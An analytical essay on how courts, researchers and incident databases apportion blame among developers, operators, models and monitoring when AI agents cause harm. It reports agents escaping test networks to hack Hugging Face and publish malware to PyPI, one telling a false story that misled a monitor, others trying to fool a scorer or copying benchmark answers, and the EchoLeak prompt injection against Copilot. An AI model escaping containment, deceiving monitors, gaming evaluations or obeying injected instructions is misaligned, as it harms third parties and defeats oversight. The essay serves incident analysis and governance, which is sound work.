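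Appeal courts are reluctant to change a percentage just because they would have chosen another, so the first decision often stands. A losing defendant has to show more than that another jury could reasonably have chosen a different number. Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing in part that McGee's share should have been "much closer to 100% than 67%".

### When a party cannot pay or cannot be sued

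If the evaluator in the dental supplier's case is bankrupt, the state's liability rule determines whether the developer or the supplier bears the evaluator's 70 percent share. Some states use a compromise called reallocation, in which the remaining parties, including the victim, divide the unpaid share in proportion to their own percentages. Here the developer would bear two thirds of that share and the supplier one third.

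| Rule, with the evaluator bankrupt | Developer pays | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $180,000 | $20,000 |
| Reallocation | $133,333 | $66,667 |
| Each pays only its own share | $40,000 | $160,000 |

Reallocation seems the fairest of the three if the victim was partly at fault, because it doesn't make either remaining party bear the whole risk of someone else's bankruptcy. If the victim did nothing wrong, reallocation gives the same result as joint and several liability. Other states use a threshold. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the full amount only if its own share is more than 50 percent, so the developer would pay $40,000.

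A similar problem arises when the law protects one of the wrongdoers from being sued, as it might protect a foreign public evaluator in an American court. The result then depends on whether jurors may assign a percentage of the blame to someone who is not a defendant. Florida's supreme court allowed this in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993). Ann Marin was hurt while her husband was driving, and the jury blamed him and another driver equally. She could not sue her husband because of a rule against suits between spouses. The court held that the other driver owed only half of her compensation for pain and similar losses, so she went without the other half.

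In a state that leaves an immune party off the verdict form, the jury divides 100 percent of the fault among the remaining parties. If the jurors kept the ratio between developer and supplier at two to one, the developer would owe $133,333, the same as under reallocation.

When jurors can blame an absent party, defendants can reduce their own share by shifting blame to it. An evaluator that is immune, bankrupt or already out of the case has little reason to defend its conduct in court, so the developer can attack it with little opposition. The victim then has to defend the evaluator to keep its share of the blame low. In the Miami case, the plaintiffs similarly wanted the jury to put less blame on the driver who had hit them.

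### Degree of responsibility and the Shapley value

Computer scientists and economists have developed formulas that divide responsibility without relying on a jury's impressions. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern start from the but-for test and measure how close each factor came to satisfying it. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor.

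If a candidate wins an election 6 to 5, each of the winner's six voters is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change before any one voter became decisive. Each voter then has a degree of 1/6, although under the but-for test nobody's vote mattered.

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how members of a group should divide what they earn together. To apply it to an accident, we imagine adding the contributing factors one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one factor turns a safe situation into a harmful one. A factor's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it causes that change, and the values add up to 1.

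The first case is an incident in which three factors were all necessary for the harm: an open network, a reckless model and no monitoring. A sealed network would have contained the model, a careful model would have stayed on its target, and a monitor would have stopped the attack in time.

Now suppose the open network was necessary, but either of the other factors would have been enough, combined with it, to cause the harm. This is quite realistic. A careful model might still access a stranger's server by mistake, and only a monitor would catch it. A reckless model might write a false explanation that fools the monitor, as Mythos 5's did in Anthropic's replays.

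There are six possible orders, and the table shows which factor completes the harm in each.

| Order in which the factors appear | All three necessary | Network plus either other factor |
|---|---|---|
| Network, model, no monitoring | No monitoring | Model |
| Network, no monitoring, model | Model | No monitoring |
| Model, network, no monitoring | No monitoring | Network |
| Model, no monitoring, network | Network | Network |
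| No monitoring, network, model | Model | Network |
| No monitoring, model, network | Network | Network |

When all three factors are necessary for the harm, each is the last one added in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Each also has a degree of responsibility of 1, because removing it alone would prevent the harm.

When the harm requires the network and either the model or the lack of monitoring, the network completes the harm in four of the six orders and the other factors in one each, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The network's degree of responsibility stays at 1. The model's falls to 1/2, because we would have to add a monitor before the outcome depended on the model, and the lack of monitoring gets 1/2 for the same reason. Scaling these degrees to add up to 100 percent gives the network 50 percent and the others 25 percent each, compared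 with 67, 17 and 17 percent under the Shapley value. The two formulas rank the factors the same way but give different shares, and the facts of the incident can't determine which formula to use.

Both formulas improve on the but-for test, which would count neither the model nor the lack of monitoring as a cause. They could help a court with the causal half of section 8, especially if replay experiments measured the rate of harm for each combination of factors.

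### Why fault has to supply the weights

The shares depend heavily on how we count the factors. If all three factors were necessary and the evaluator controlled two of them, the network and the monitoring, its Shapley values add up to 67 percent and the developer gets 33 percent. If we instead count each company as one factor, each gets 50 percent, because both were necessary. An evaluator could therefore lower its share by persuading the court to describe its two lapses as one.

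The effect is larger when either the model or the lack of monitoring, combined with the open network, would have been enough to cause the harm. The model gets 17 percent of the responsibility if it is counted as a separate factor. If factors are grouped by company, the developer gets none, because the evaluator's open network and missing monitor would have caused the harm even with a careful model.

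Neither formula uses any information about how anyone behaved, which is a more basic problem. Suppose an engineer had tested the gateway twice, but a hosting company then changed a setting overnight and left it open. Now suppose it was open because a manager had ignored three alarms to save an afternoon's work. The network has the same causal role in both versions, so it gets the same number, but hardly anyone would blame the evaluator equally for both. In the first version the evaluator may not have been negligent, in which case the law would assign it no share.

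Chockler and Halpern recognised part of this problem and defined a separate degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. That marksman alone is responsible for the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This measure captures uncertainty well, but it doesn't account for whether a company should have known more than it did, or how bad it was to go ahead.

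A weighted version of the Shapley value lets some participants count for more than others. When every factor was necessary, it divides responsibility in proportion to the weights. If a jury weighted the network at 50, the lack of monitoring at 20 and the model at 30, the formula would return 50, 20 and 30 percent, so the shares would come entirely from the jury's judgment about fault. If both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design were necessary for the crash, the unweighted value would be 50 percent each, so the fact that both were necessary cannot by itself explain the jury's split of 67 and 33 percent.

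### How people assign cause and blame to an AI

Jurors supply the weights, so it matters how ordinary people judge these cases. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacked hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the harm, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the harm would have been without that party.

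In the first experiment, a user called Henry Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to hack a bank. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Brown explicitly told it to hack the bank, his blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. The ratings were almost the same whether the AI chose only the method or both the goal and the method.

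The third experiment reversed the roles: the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When Brown chose the method himself, he scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice in the second experiment. People did blame the AI, but less than they blamed a human for the same act.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, Brown gave his vague instruction and went grocery shopping, and the developer had not tested the AI's security adequately. In the other, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI to beat its competitors even though tests had shown that it could suggest ways to attack banks.

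| Average blame, 0 to 100 | AI chose to hack | User ordered the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 82 | 78 |
| AI system | 68 | 49 |
| User | 36 | 88 |

The developer got a high score in both versions, although it was the furthest from the harm. Participants blamed it about as much for not testing as for ignoring its test results. Section 8 treats awareness of a risk as a reason for a larger share, so a lawyer might have expected a higher score for the developer that knew of the risk. But the versions differed in more than the developer's knowledge. Brown's conduct also changed, and a deliberate criminal may have drawn attention away from the developer.

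Carro and Lagnado also conclude that the developer's presence reduced the blame on the user without reducing the blame on the AI. They compare Brown's 36 with his score of 50 for the vague instruction in the second experiment. But of these stories, only the one in the second experiment mentioned that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. Compared with the 45 he scored in the first experiment, where the campaign was also absent, the drop is 9 points instead of 14. On the other hand, only the version with the developer had him leave the AI unsupervised, which should have raised his score.

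The fifth experiment provides better evidence that the description matters. It divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Brown's causal rating fell to 25, from 51 in the second experiment and 42 in the first, although he had given the same vague instruction. The Shapley value has a similar weakness because its result depends on how many factors we count. An operator's lawyer might therefore benefit from describing the failures of the model, the harness and the safeguards as separate failures by the companies that made them.

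Real jurors would have to convert such views into percentages without giving any to the AI. For the case where the AI chose to hack, dropping its score and scaling the other two to add up to 100 gives the developer 69 percent and the user 31 percent. That is almost the reverse of the Tesla verdict. The difference is plausible because Brown had only made a vague request, while McGee had driven recklessly. The calculation is only a rough guide, because participants rated each party separately and were not asked where the AI's blame should go. They also had no judge's instructions, no arguments from lawyers and no other jurors to persuade them, and the story told them exactly what everyone had done.

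When Brown ordered the hack, the same calculation gives him 53 percent and the developer 47 percent. A court might never let a jury reach that split, because a user's deliberate crime can be a superseding cause. That defence would be weaker in the experiment, where the developer had been warned. A developer facing a jury with similar views would have good reason to raise this defence with the judge before trial, since jurors may not think a user's crime excuses the company that made the tool.

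## Recording several causes in incident databases

Juries will see only a small share of agent incidents. Much of what outsiders learn about the rest comes from incident databases, which collect accounts of AI failures and label each one. An incident taxonomy is the set of labels and the rules for applying them.

Researchers use the labels to count incidents, engineers to find out what to repair, and regulators to decide what companies must report. Counting requires clear categories and a rule for where one incident ends and the next begins. Engineers want a list of every condition that somebody could have changed. Regulators need a definition that companies can apply within days, long before anyone has finished investigating.

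A single "cause" field is bad for all of these purposes. An editor filling one in for the Irregular intrusions would have to choose between the model and the configuration. Either choice would leave out part of the cause, because the network was open and some models carried on after seeing that their targets were real. The editor's choice would also depend on when they made it, since Anthropic put more of the blame on its models in September than in July.

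### One probable cause and several contributing factors

Accident investigators dealt with this problem long before AI agents. On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over when necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

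The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. It named one probable cause, which was that Vasquez had failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed contributing factors that other parties controlled:

- Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively, and done too little about their tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.
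- Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

The NTSB does not decide who was at fault or who must pay, and federal law bars anyone from using its report in a suit for damages over the accident. The bar covers the board's conclusions but not its investigators' factual reports, which a victim can still use. In this case, Uber settled separately with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

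This is a good model for agent incidents, except for the line about probable cause. The NTSB used that line for Vasquez, who had the least say in how Uber ran its tests, and most readers take it as a finding of blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly controlled. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau avoids this problem by listing contributing factors instead of a probable cause. It defines these roughly as factors without which the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious. This definition is close to the but-for test and allows any number of causes.

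### What the existing schemes record

| Scheme | What it records about cause | Several causes per incident? |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy | Whether someone can link the harm directly to an AI system | It classifies harms, not causes |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | Technical failures, each known or potential | Yes |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity, intent and timing | One value for each |
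| OECD definition | Development, use or malfunction, leading to harm directly or indirectly | Yes |
| Agent Incident Registry | The AI's role, and the mechanisms involved | One role, several mechanisms |
| Ezell and colleagues' framework | System, contextual and cognitive factors | Yes |
| VERIS (cybersecurity) | Actors and their actions | Yes |

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from news reports and submissions, hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. For the taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two people classified each incident independently and others reviewed their work. But CSET stopped annotating in June 2024,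 after nearly 300 incidents, so its labels don't cover any of the agent intrusions of 2026.

MIT's causal taxonomy is the most likely to mislead. The coder has to decide whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it happened before or after deployment. For the package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, only the timing is easy to code. Choosing "AI" as the entity leaves out Irregular's open network, and choosing "human" leaves out the model's conduct. The third option, "other", conveys almost nothing. The value for intent then depends on the entity chosen, because the model meant to publish malware but nobody at Irregular meant to leave a route to the internet.

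*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer catalogue of 487 records that has the same difficulty in one field and avoids it in another. Its role field allows only one of four values. In 380 records (78 percent), the value is that the agent acted, which means only that an agent took the consequential step, not that it caused the incident. Coders flagged the role as debatable in 113 records. The registry also labels the mechanisms involved, using ten categories from the security organisation OWASP, and a record can have any number of these labels. The 451 records within the scope of those categories have 964 labels in total, and 350 of the records have more than one.

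GMF goes further by asking coders to separate what they know from what they suspect. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, report an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident for the first 41 incidents. Slightly more than half of all their annotations were only potential. That proportion is realistic for work based on press reports, and a scheme without the distinction would have presented guesses as findings. GMF's weakness is that it looks for technical failures, so it can miss serious mistakes of other kinds, such as two companies each assuming that the other has checked the network.

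In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) designed a framework for agents that borrows from the study of human error in aviation. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice, though the framework does not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

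All three types of cause can apply to one incident. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers found that a malicious email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Copilot's software did not filter out the instructions (a system factor), an attacker could put them in the inbox (a contextual factor), and the model either mistook them for a request from the user or recognised them and complied (a cognitive error). Ezell and colleagues note that, without the model's reasoning and the activity logs, nobody outside Microsoft could tell which cognitive error occurred.

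The framework is the best of these for deciding what to investigate, but its categories don't match the boundaries between organisations. Training and the harness are both system factors, even though one company may have trained the model and another built the harness. Anyone who wants to know which company should repair what has to add who made each part.

VERIS, a vocabulary that Verizon developed for recording security breaches, comes closer because an analyst can list several actors and several actions for one breach, including errors as well as attacks. For the PyPI incident, the analyst could enter hacking for the break-in at the security vendor and a "misconfiguration" error for the open network. However, VERIS classifies actors by their relation to the victim. Anthropic and Irregular were both outside the vendor, so the categories alone would not distinguish them.

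The OECD's definition of an AI incident allows for several causes. It covers harm that results, directly or indirectly, from the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems, so a developer, an operator and a model can all have contributed. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, uses this definition and sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. But the definition doesn't require anyone to record how much evidence there is for each cause, and none of these schemes has a field for that beyond GMF's choice between known and potential.

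### How databases coded the incidents of 2026

The visible fields in the AI Incident Database identify parties rather than causes. Its entry *Incident 1604* (2026) covers the Hugging Face intrusion and lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and one of the harmed parties. That is accurate, since the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, but the fields don't show that OpenAI had months of warnings. The entry also lists Hugging Face's servers among the "implicated" AI systems, which confuses the target with the cause.

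The entry for the PyPI package, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), names Anthropic as developer and both Irregular and Anthropic as deployers, which is better than naming only one of them. The editor used the disclosure date, July 30, as the incident date because Anthropic had not disclosed when the upload happened. A note explains this, but anyone who plots the downloaded dates will see a cluster of agent attacks on the day they were disclosed.

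The AI Incident Database also varies in what it counts as one incident. It gave Anthropic's three July disclosures separate numbers, although one of them involved four runs, and gave the January incident a fourth number when Anthropic disclosed it. Google's Gemini models broke into three companies during an Irregular test, but the database recorded this as one incident. (According to that entry, Google said that Gemini stopped each intrusion after recognising that the target was real.) The 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test also share one number. Anthropic's models therefore have four times as many records as Google's for incidents on Irregular's network, but the ratio of organisations they broke into is about four to three.

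The OECD's incident monitor, which builds its entries automatically from news stories, made the opposite mistake and split one event, the Hugging Face intrusion, into at least five entries. The first, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dates from July 20, when the public did not yet know whose agent it was. Later entries followed new details, such as the hacking of a Modal customer in OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). Then in August the monitor merged separate events. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) describes models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as attacking outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face", although only OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

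The monitor's explanations of cause are also machine-written, and they emphasise the AI's role. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) calls the system's role "pivotal" and its malfunction a direct cause. The explanation is meant to help decide whether the event belongs in a database of AI incidents, and it is sufficient for that, but it does not establish that the model mattered more than OpenAI's decision to restart its tests.

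Recording separate incidents as one can lead people to fix the wrong problem. ComplexDiscovery warned in August against treating the summer's disclosures as one escape repeated at several laboratories. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw, Anthropic's and Meta's used a connection that somebody had left open, and AISI had allowed internet access. In another case, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 copied a benchmark's answers from GitHub, which the test's network rules had left reachable. Sealing the network properly would have stopped most of these incidents, but patching Artifactory would not have helped Irregular's clients.

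### Whether coders agree with one another

If two trained labelers label the same incident differently, totals based on their labels are unreliable. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when labelers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports the highest agreement between coders, a kappa of 0.89, but it covers outages rather than harmful agents. Its coders sorted 31 incidents into four root causes, such as infrastructure failure. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.71 for cases from the AI Incident Database, where each incident could have several types of failure. Limiting coders to one cause may explain little of this difference, because the engineers in the first study worked on a narrow kind of incident and had refined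 their rulebook on a pilot sample.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) measured agreement differently, as the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either used. Average agreement among three people coding five security incidents was 0.71, while ChatGPT's agreement with them was about 0.55. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the ChatGPT figure is a poor guide to what automated coding could do now. Five incidents are also too few to make either figure reliable.

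Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure for their registry. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the check could catch errors but not measure independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company an interest in how the registry describes the danger.

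High agreement between coders doesn't make a label correct. In August 2026, two coders relying on Anthropic's July account would probably both have labelled the PyPI incident a configuration failure. Their kappa would have been excellent, but they would have missed half of what Anthropic reported in September. Narrower questions would help, such as whether a factor was present, who controlled it and how strong the evidence is. Coders would probably agree more on who built the network than on whether a different model would have stopped.

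### The case for and against leaving out blame

People who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. If the mistake was inadvertent and they report it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The regulator gives up some penalties and in return learns about dangers that would otherwise go unreported.

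The lawsuits over Hugging Face show why AI companies might want similar protection. LASST took much of its account from reports that OpenAI and METR had published. American courts mostly let plaintiffs use a company's own analysis of an accident, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish less next time. Incident counts can also discourage openness. Kumar and colleagues note that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in the data.

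A pilot is usually on the plane and can be hurt in a crash, but a developer rarely suffers the harm that its agent does to a stranger. The prospect of paying compensation is therefore a larger part of the developer's reason to be careful. If blame-free recording also kept evidence from victims, it would protect the companies that had harmed them.

The NTSB can leave blame aside because it runs its own investigations and can compel people to produce evidence. In AI, the company under examination usually writes the first account and holds nearly all the evidence. METR wants outside researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.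 METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, so the researchers would have to choose which ones to investigate.

The American transport rules suggest a reasonable compromise. Investigators could record who controlled each factor without judging whether anyone was careless, and the law could keep their conclusions out of damages suits while leaving the underlying logs and facts available. I would not extend that protection to a company's report about itself, because the company could then shield its account by calling it an investigation.

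Recording several causes depends on someone keeping the logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic discovered its January incident about seven months later, in August, because it still had the test transcripts. Under American court rules, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data once it can anticipate a lawsuit, which it can't do if no one has noticed the intrusion.

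### Which incidents the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 includes an example of an indirect link, in which a doctor relies on an AI system's wrong analysis of a scan and gives the wrong treatment. The developer might blame the doctor in a negligence case, but the incident would still be reportable.

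Article 73 imposes the duty on providers of high-risk systems. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines as 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. A provider has to report once a causal link is reasonably likely, without waiting for proof. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. These rules are sensible for incidents with many causes. However, "high-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, so Article 73 would not normally apply to a hacking test.

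Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds the details. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, update an unresolved report at least every four weeks, and describe the chain of events and analyse its root causes, including failures of safeguards. Ezell and colleagues complained that a draft of the Code did not explain how to do a root cause analysis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final version. Meta refused, but Article 55 still applies to it.

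The Act is weak on testing because it exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines it as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that leaves a simulation by accident does not fit that definition well. The exemption would probably cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and Mythos 5 if Anthropic had not yet released it. It would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack but was already on the market.

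California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the opposite problem. It covers frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training (more than 10^26 operations), whether or not the developer has released them. An incident in a test can therefore qualify. But Sidhu and colleagues set out four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the bar for each is high:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
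- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The 2026 intrusions injured nobody, so only the last kind could apply. That kind excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a scorer they believed would check their work, which is arguably an attempt to get around monitoring. The case is weaker for Mythos 5 because Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal evidence of what it had done, although its false story about a simulation misled a monitor in later tests.

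California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, so it does not apply to any of these incidents.

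None of these rules clearly required Anthropic to report the PyPI incident. Data breach laws may have required the hacked companies to report it, but those duties generally begin when a company learns of a breach, and the companies Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. The public knows about the incident mainly because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look and Anthropic chose to publish. A duty to report any unauthorised access by an agent to an outsider's system, whether or not the model is on the market, would cover such incidents. It would need a simple form for minor cases, such as an agent opening the wrong web page, because regulators would otherwise receive thousands of reports about them.

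The rules also exclude near misses. AISI found no real-world harm from the attack on myNetwork, so the EU's definition would exclude it even without the exemption for testing. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, which makes it more useful for learning from cases like this one, where the attack failed mainly because a stranger was alert.

### A sample record for the Mythos 5 package

The record below starts with the NTSB's list of factors and adds columns for who controlled each factor and for evidence on whether the harm would have happened without it. The published malware and the later intrusion into a security vendor's database are two harms that need separate treatment. The fault column is left blank for a court to fill in if necessary.

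| Factor | Who controlled it | But-for evidence | Strength | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Irregular | Without it, the model could not have reached PyPI | Strong | |
| False statement that there was no internet access | Anthropic | No published replay gives the model a truthful prompt from the start | Untested | |
| No stated scope | Anthropic | A reminder stopped 90% of replays when it came last, and 40% when it came three turns earlier | Mixed | |
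| Model's disposition | Anthropic | Severe harm in 82% of simulated runs, against 31% with Opus 5 | Moderate | |
| Safeguards off | Anthropic, in agreement with Irregular | Classifiers would have blocked the attack, and the whole test with it | Strong | |
| No effective live monitoring | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic's new live monitors catch such escapes, but its offline monitor flagged only about 1% of actions | Moderate | |
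| Email provider that PyPI had not blocked | PyPI | The model had tried many others and might have found another | Untested | |
| Scanner that leaked credentials | Security vendor | Necessary for entering the database, but not for publishing the package | Strong, for the second harm only | |

"Strong" in this table describes the evidence, not how badly anyone behaved. The evidence about safeguards is strong, even though there was a good reason to switch them off. The false statement may have been one of the more careless mistakes, but the evidence about it is missing.

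The record should also keep its earlier versions, with dates:

- **July 30, 2026.** Anthropic discloses the incident and attributes it mainly to the harness and operations. The model's disposition goes in as a potential factor. Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have prevented the intrusion.
- **August 31, 2026.** Anthropic announces that an in-depth analysis is under way, so the July attribution becomes provisional.
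- **September 9, 2026.** Anthropic publishes its replays. The evidence about the model's disposition becomes moderate, and the evidence about scope becomes mixed.
- **Still open.** METR's review and a replay with a truthful prompt.

Overwriting the July version would make the record tidier but less useful, because researchers could no longer see how much a company's first explanation had changed, and courts could not see what each company knew at a particular time. The AI Incident Database already preserves some of this history by attaching Anthropic's September report to the existing entries.

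A record like this takes much longer to write than a one-word label, and nobody will run replays for most incidents. An editor could still complete the first two columns from public accounts and mark the evidence "untested", which would be more honest than the usual practice and not much slower.

### How the counting rule changes the totals

Five incidents are enough to show how much the rule matters: the Opus 4.7 break-ins, the PyPI package, the Hugging Face intrusion, the attack on myNetwork and the Kiro outage. Of the three groups of causes, "set-up" covers networks, permissions and instructions, and "supervision" covers monitoring, review and the response to warnings.

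Under single-cause counting, the coder uses the first explanation that the responsible organisation gave. This is set-up for Anthropic's two incidents and for Kiro, and the model's behaviour for the other two. Multiple-cause counting includes every factor with reasonable public support. The model's behaviour, set-up and supervision all qualify in every incident except Kiro, where only set-up and supervision do because Amazon has not published enough to judge the agent. Fractional counting gives each incident a total of 1 and divides it equally among its factors.

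| Cause | Single | Multiple | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's behaviour | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Set-up | 3 | 5 | 1.83 |
| Supervision | 0 | 5 | 1.83 |
| Total | 5 | 14 | 5 |

Supervision is listed as a cause in none of the incidents when the database records one cause for each, and in all of them when it records several. No organisation named it first, so an annual summary based on single causes would give no reason to spend money on monitoring. A company can also easily change the single-cause column by carefully choosing the first sentence of its announcement.

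Multiple-cause counting is the best rule for learning, provided that nobody adds up the counts. The total of 14 is not the number of incidents, because one incident can count under several causes. It is more useful to report that poor supervision contributed to all five incidents, which does not rule out set-up contributing to all five as well.

Fractional counting keeps the total at 5, which is convenient for a chart, but the fractions depend on how finely the coder divides the factors. If the coder splits set-up into "network" and "instructions" for Anthropic's two incidents, each incident has four factors instead of three. The model's total falls from 1.33 to 1.17 and the total for set-up as a whole rises from 1.83 to 2.17, although the coder has learned nothing new about anyone involved. Formal shares of responsibility have the same defect, and there is even less reason to treat an equal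 division as a measure of blame.

These totals cannot measure risk, whichever counting rule is used. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry has no denominators, so nobody knows how many agent runs ended without incident. The share of records involving actual harm also depends on who chose to publish. Among the registry's records in which a generative system acted, that share is 24 percent, but it rises to 40 percent without the ten largest sources, several of which mostly publish demonstrations of possible attacks.
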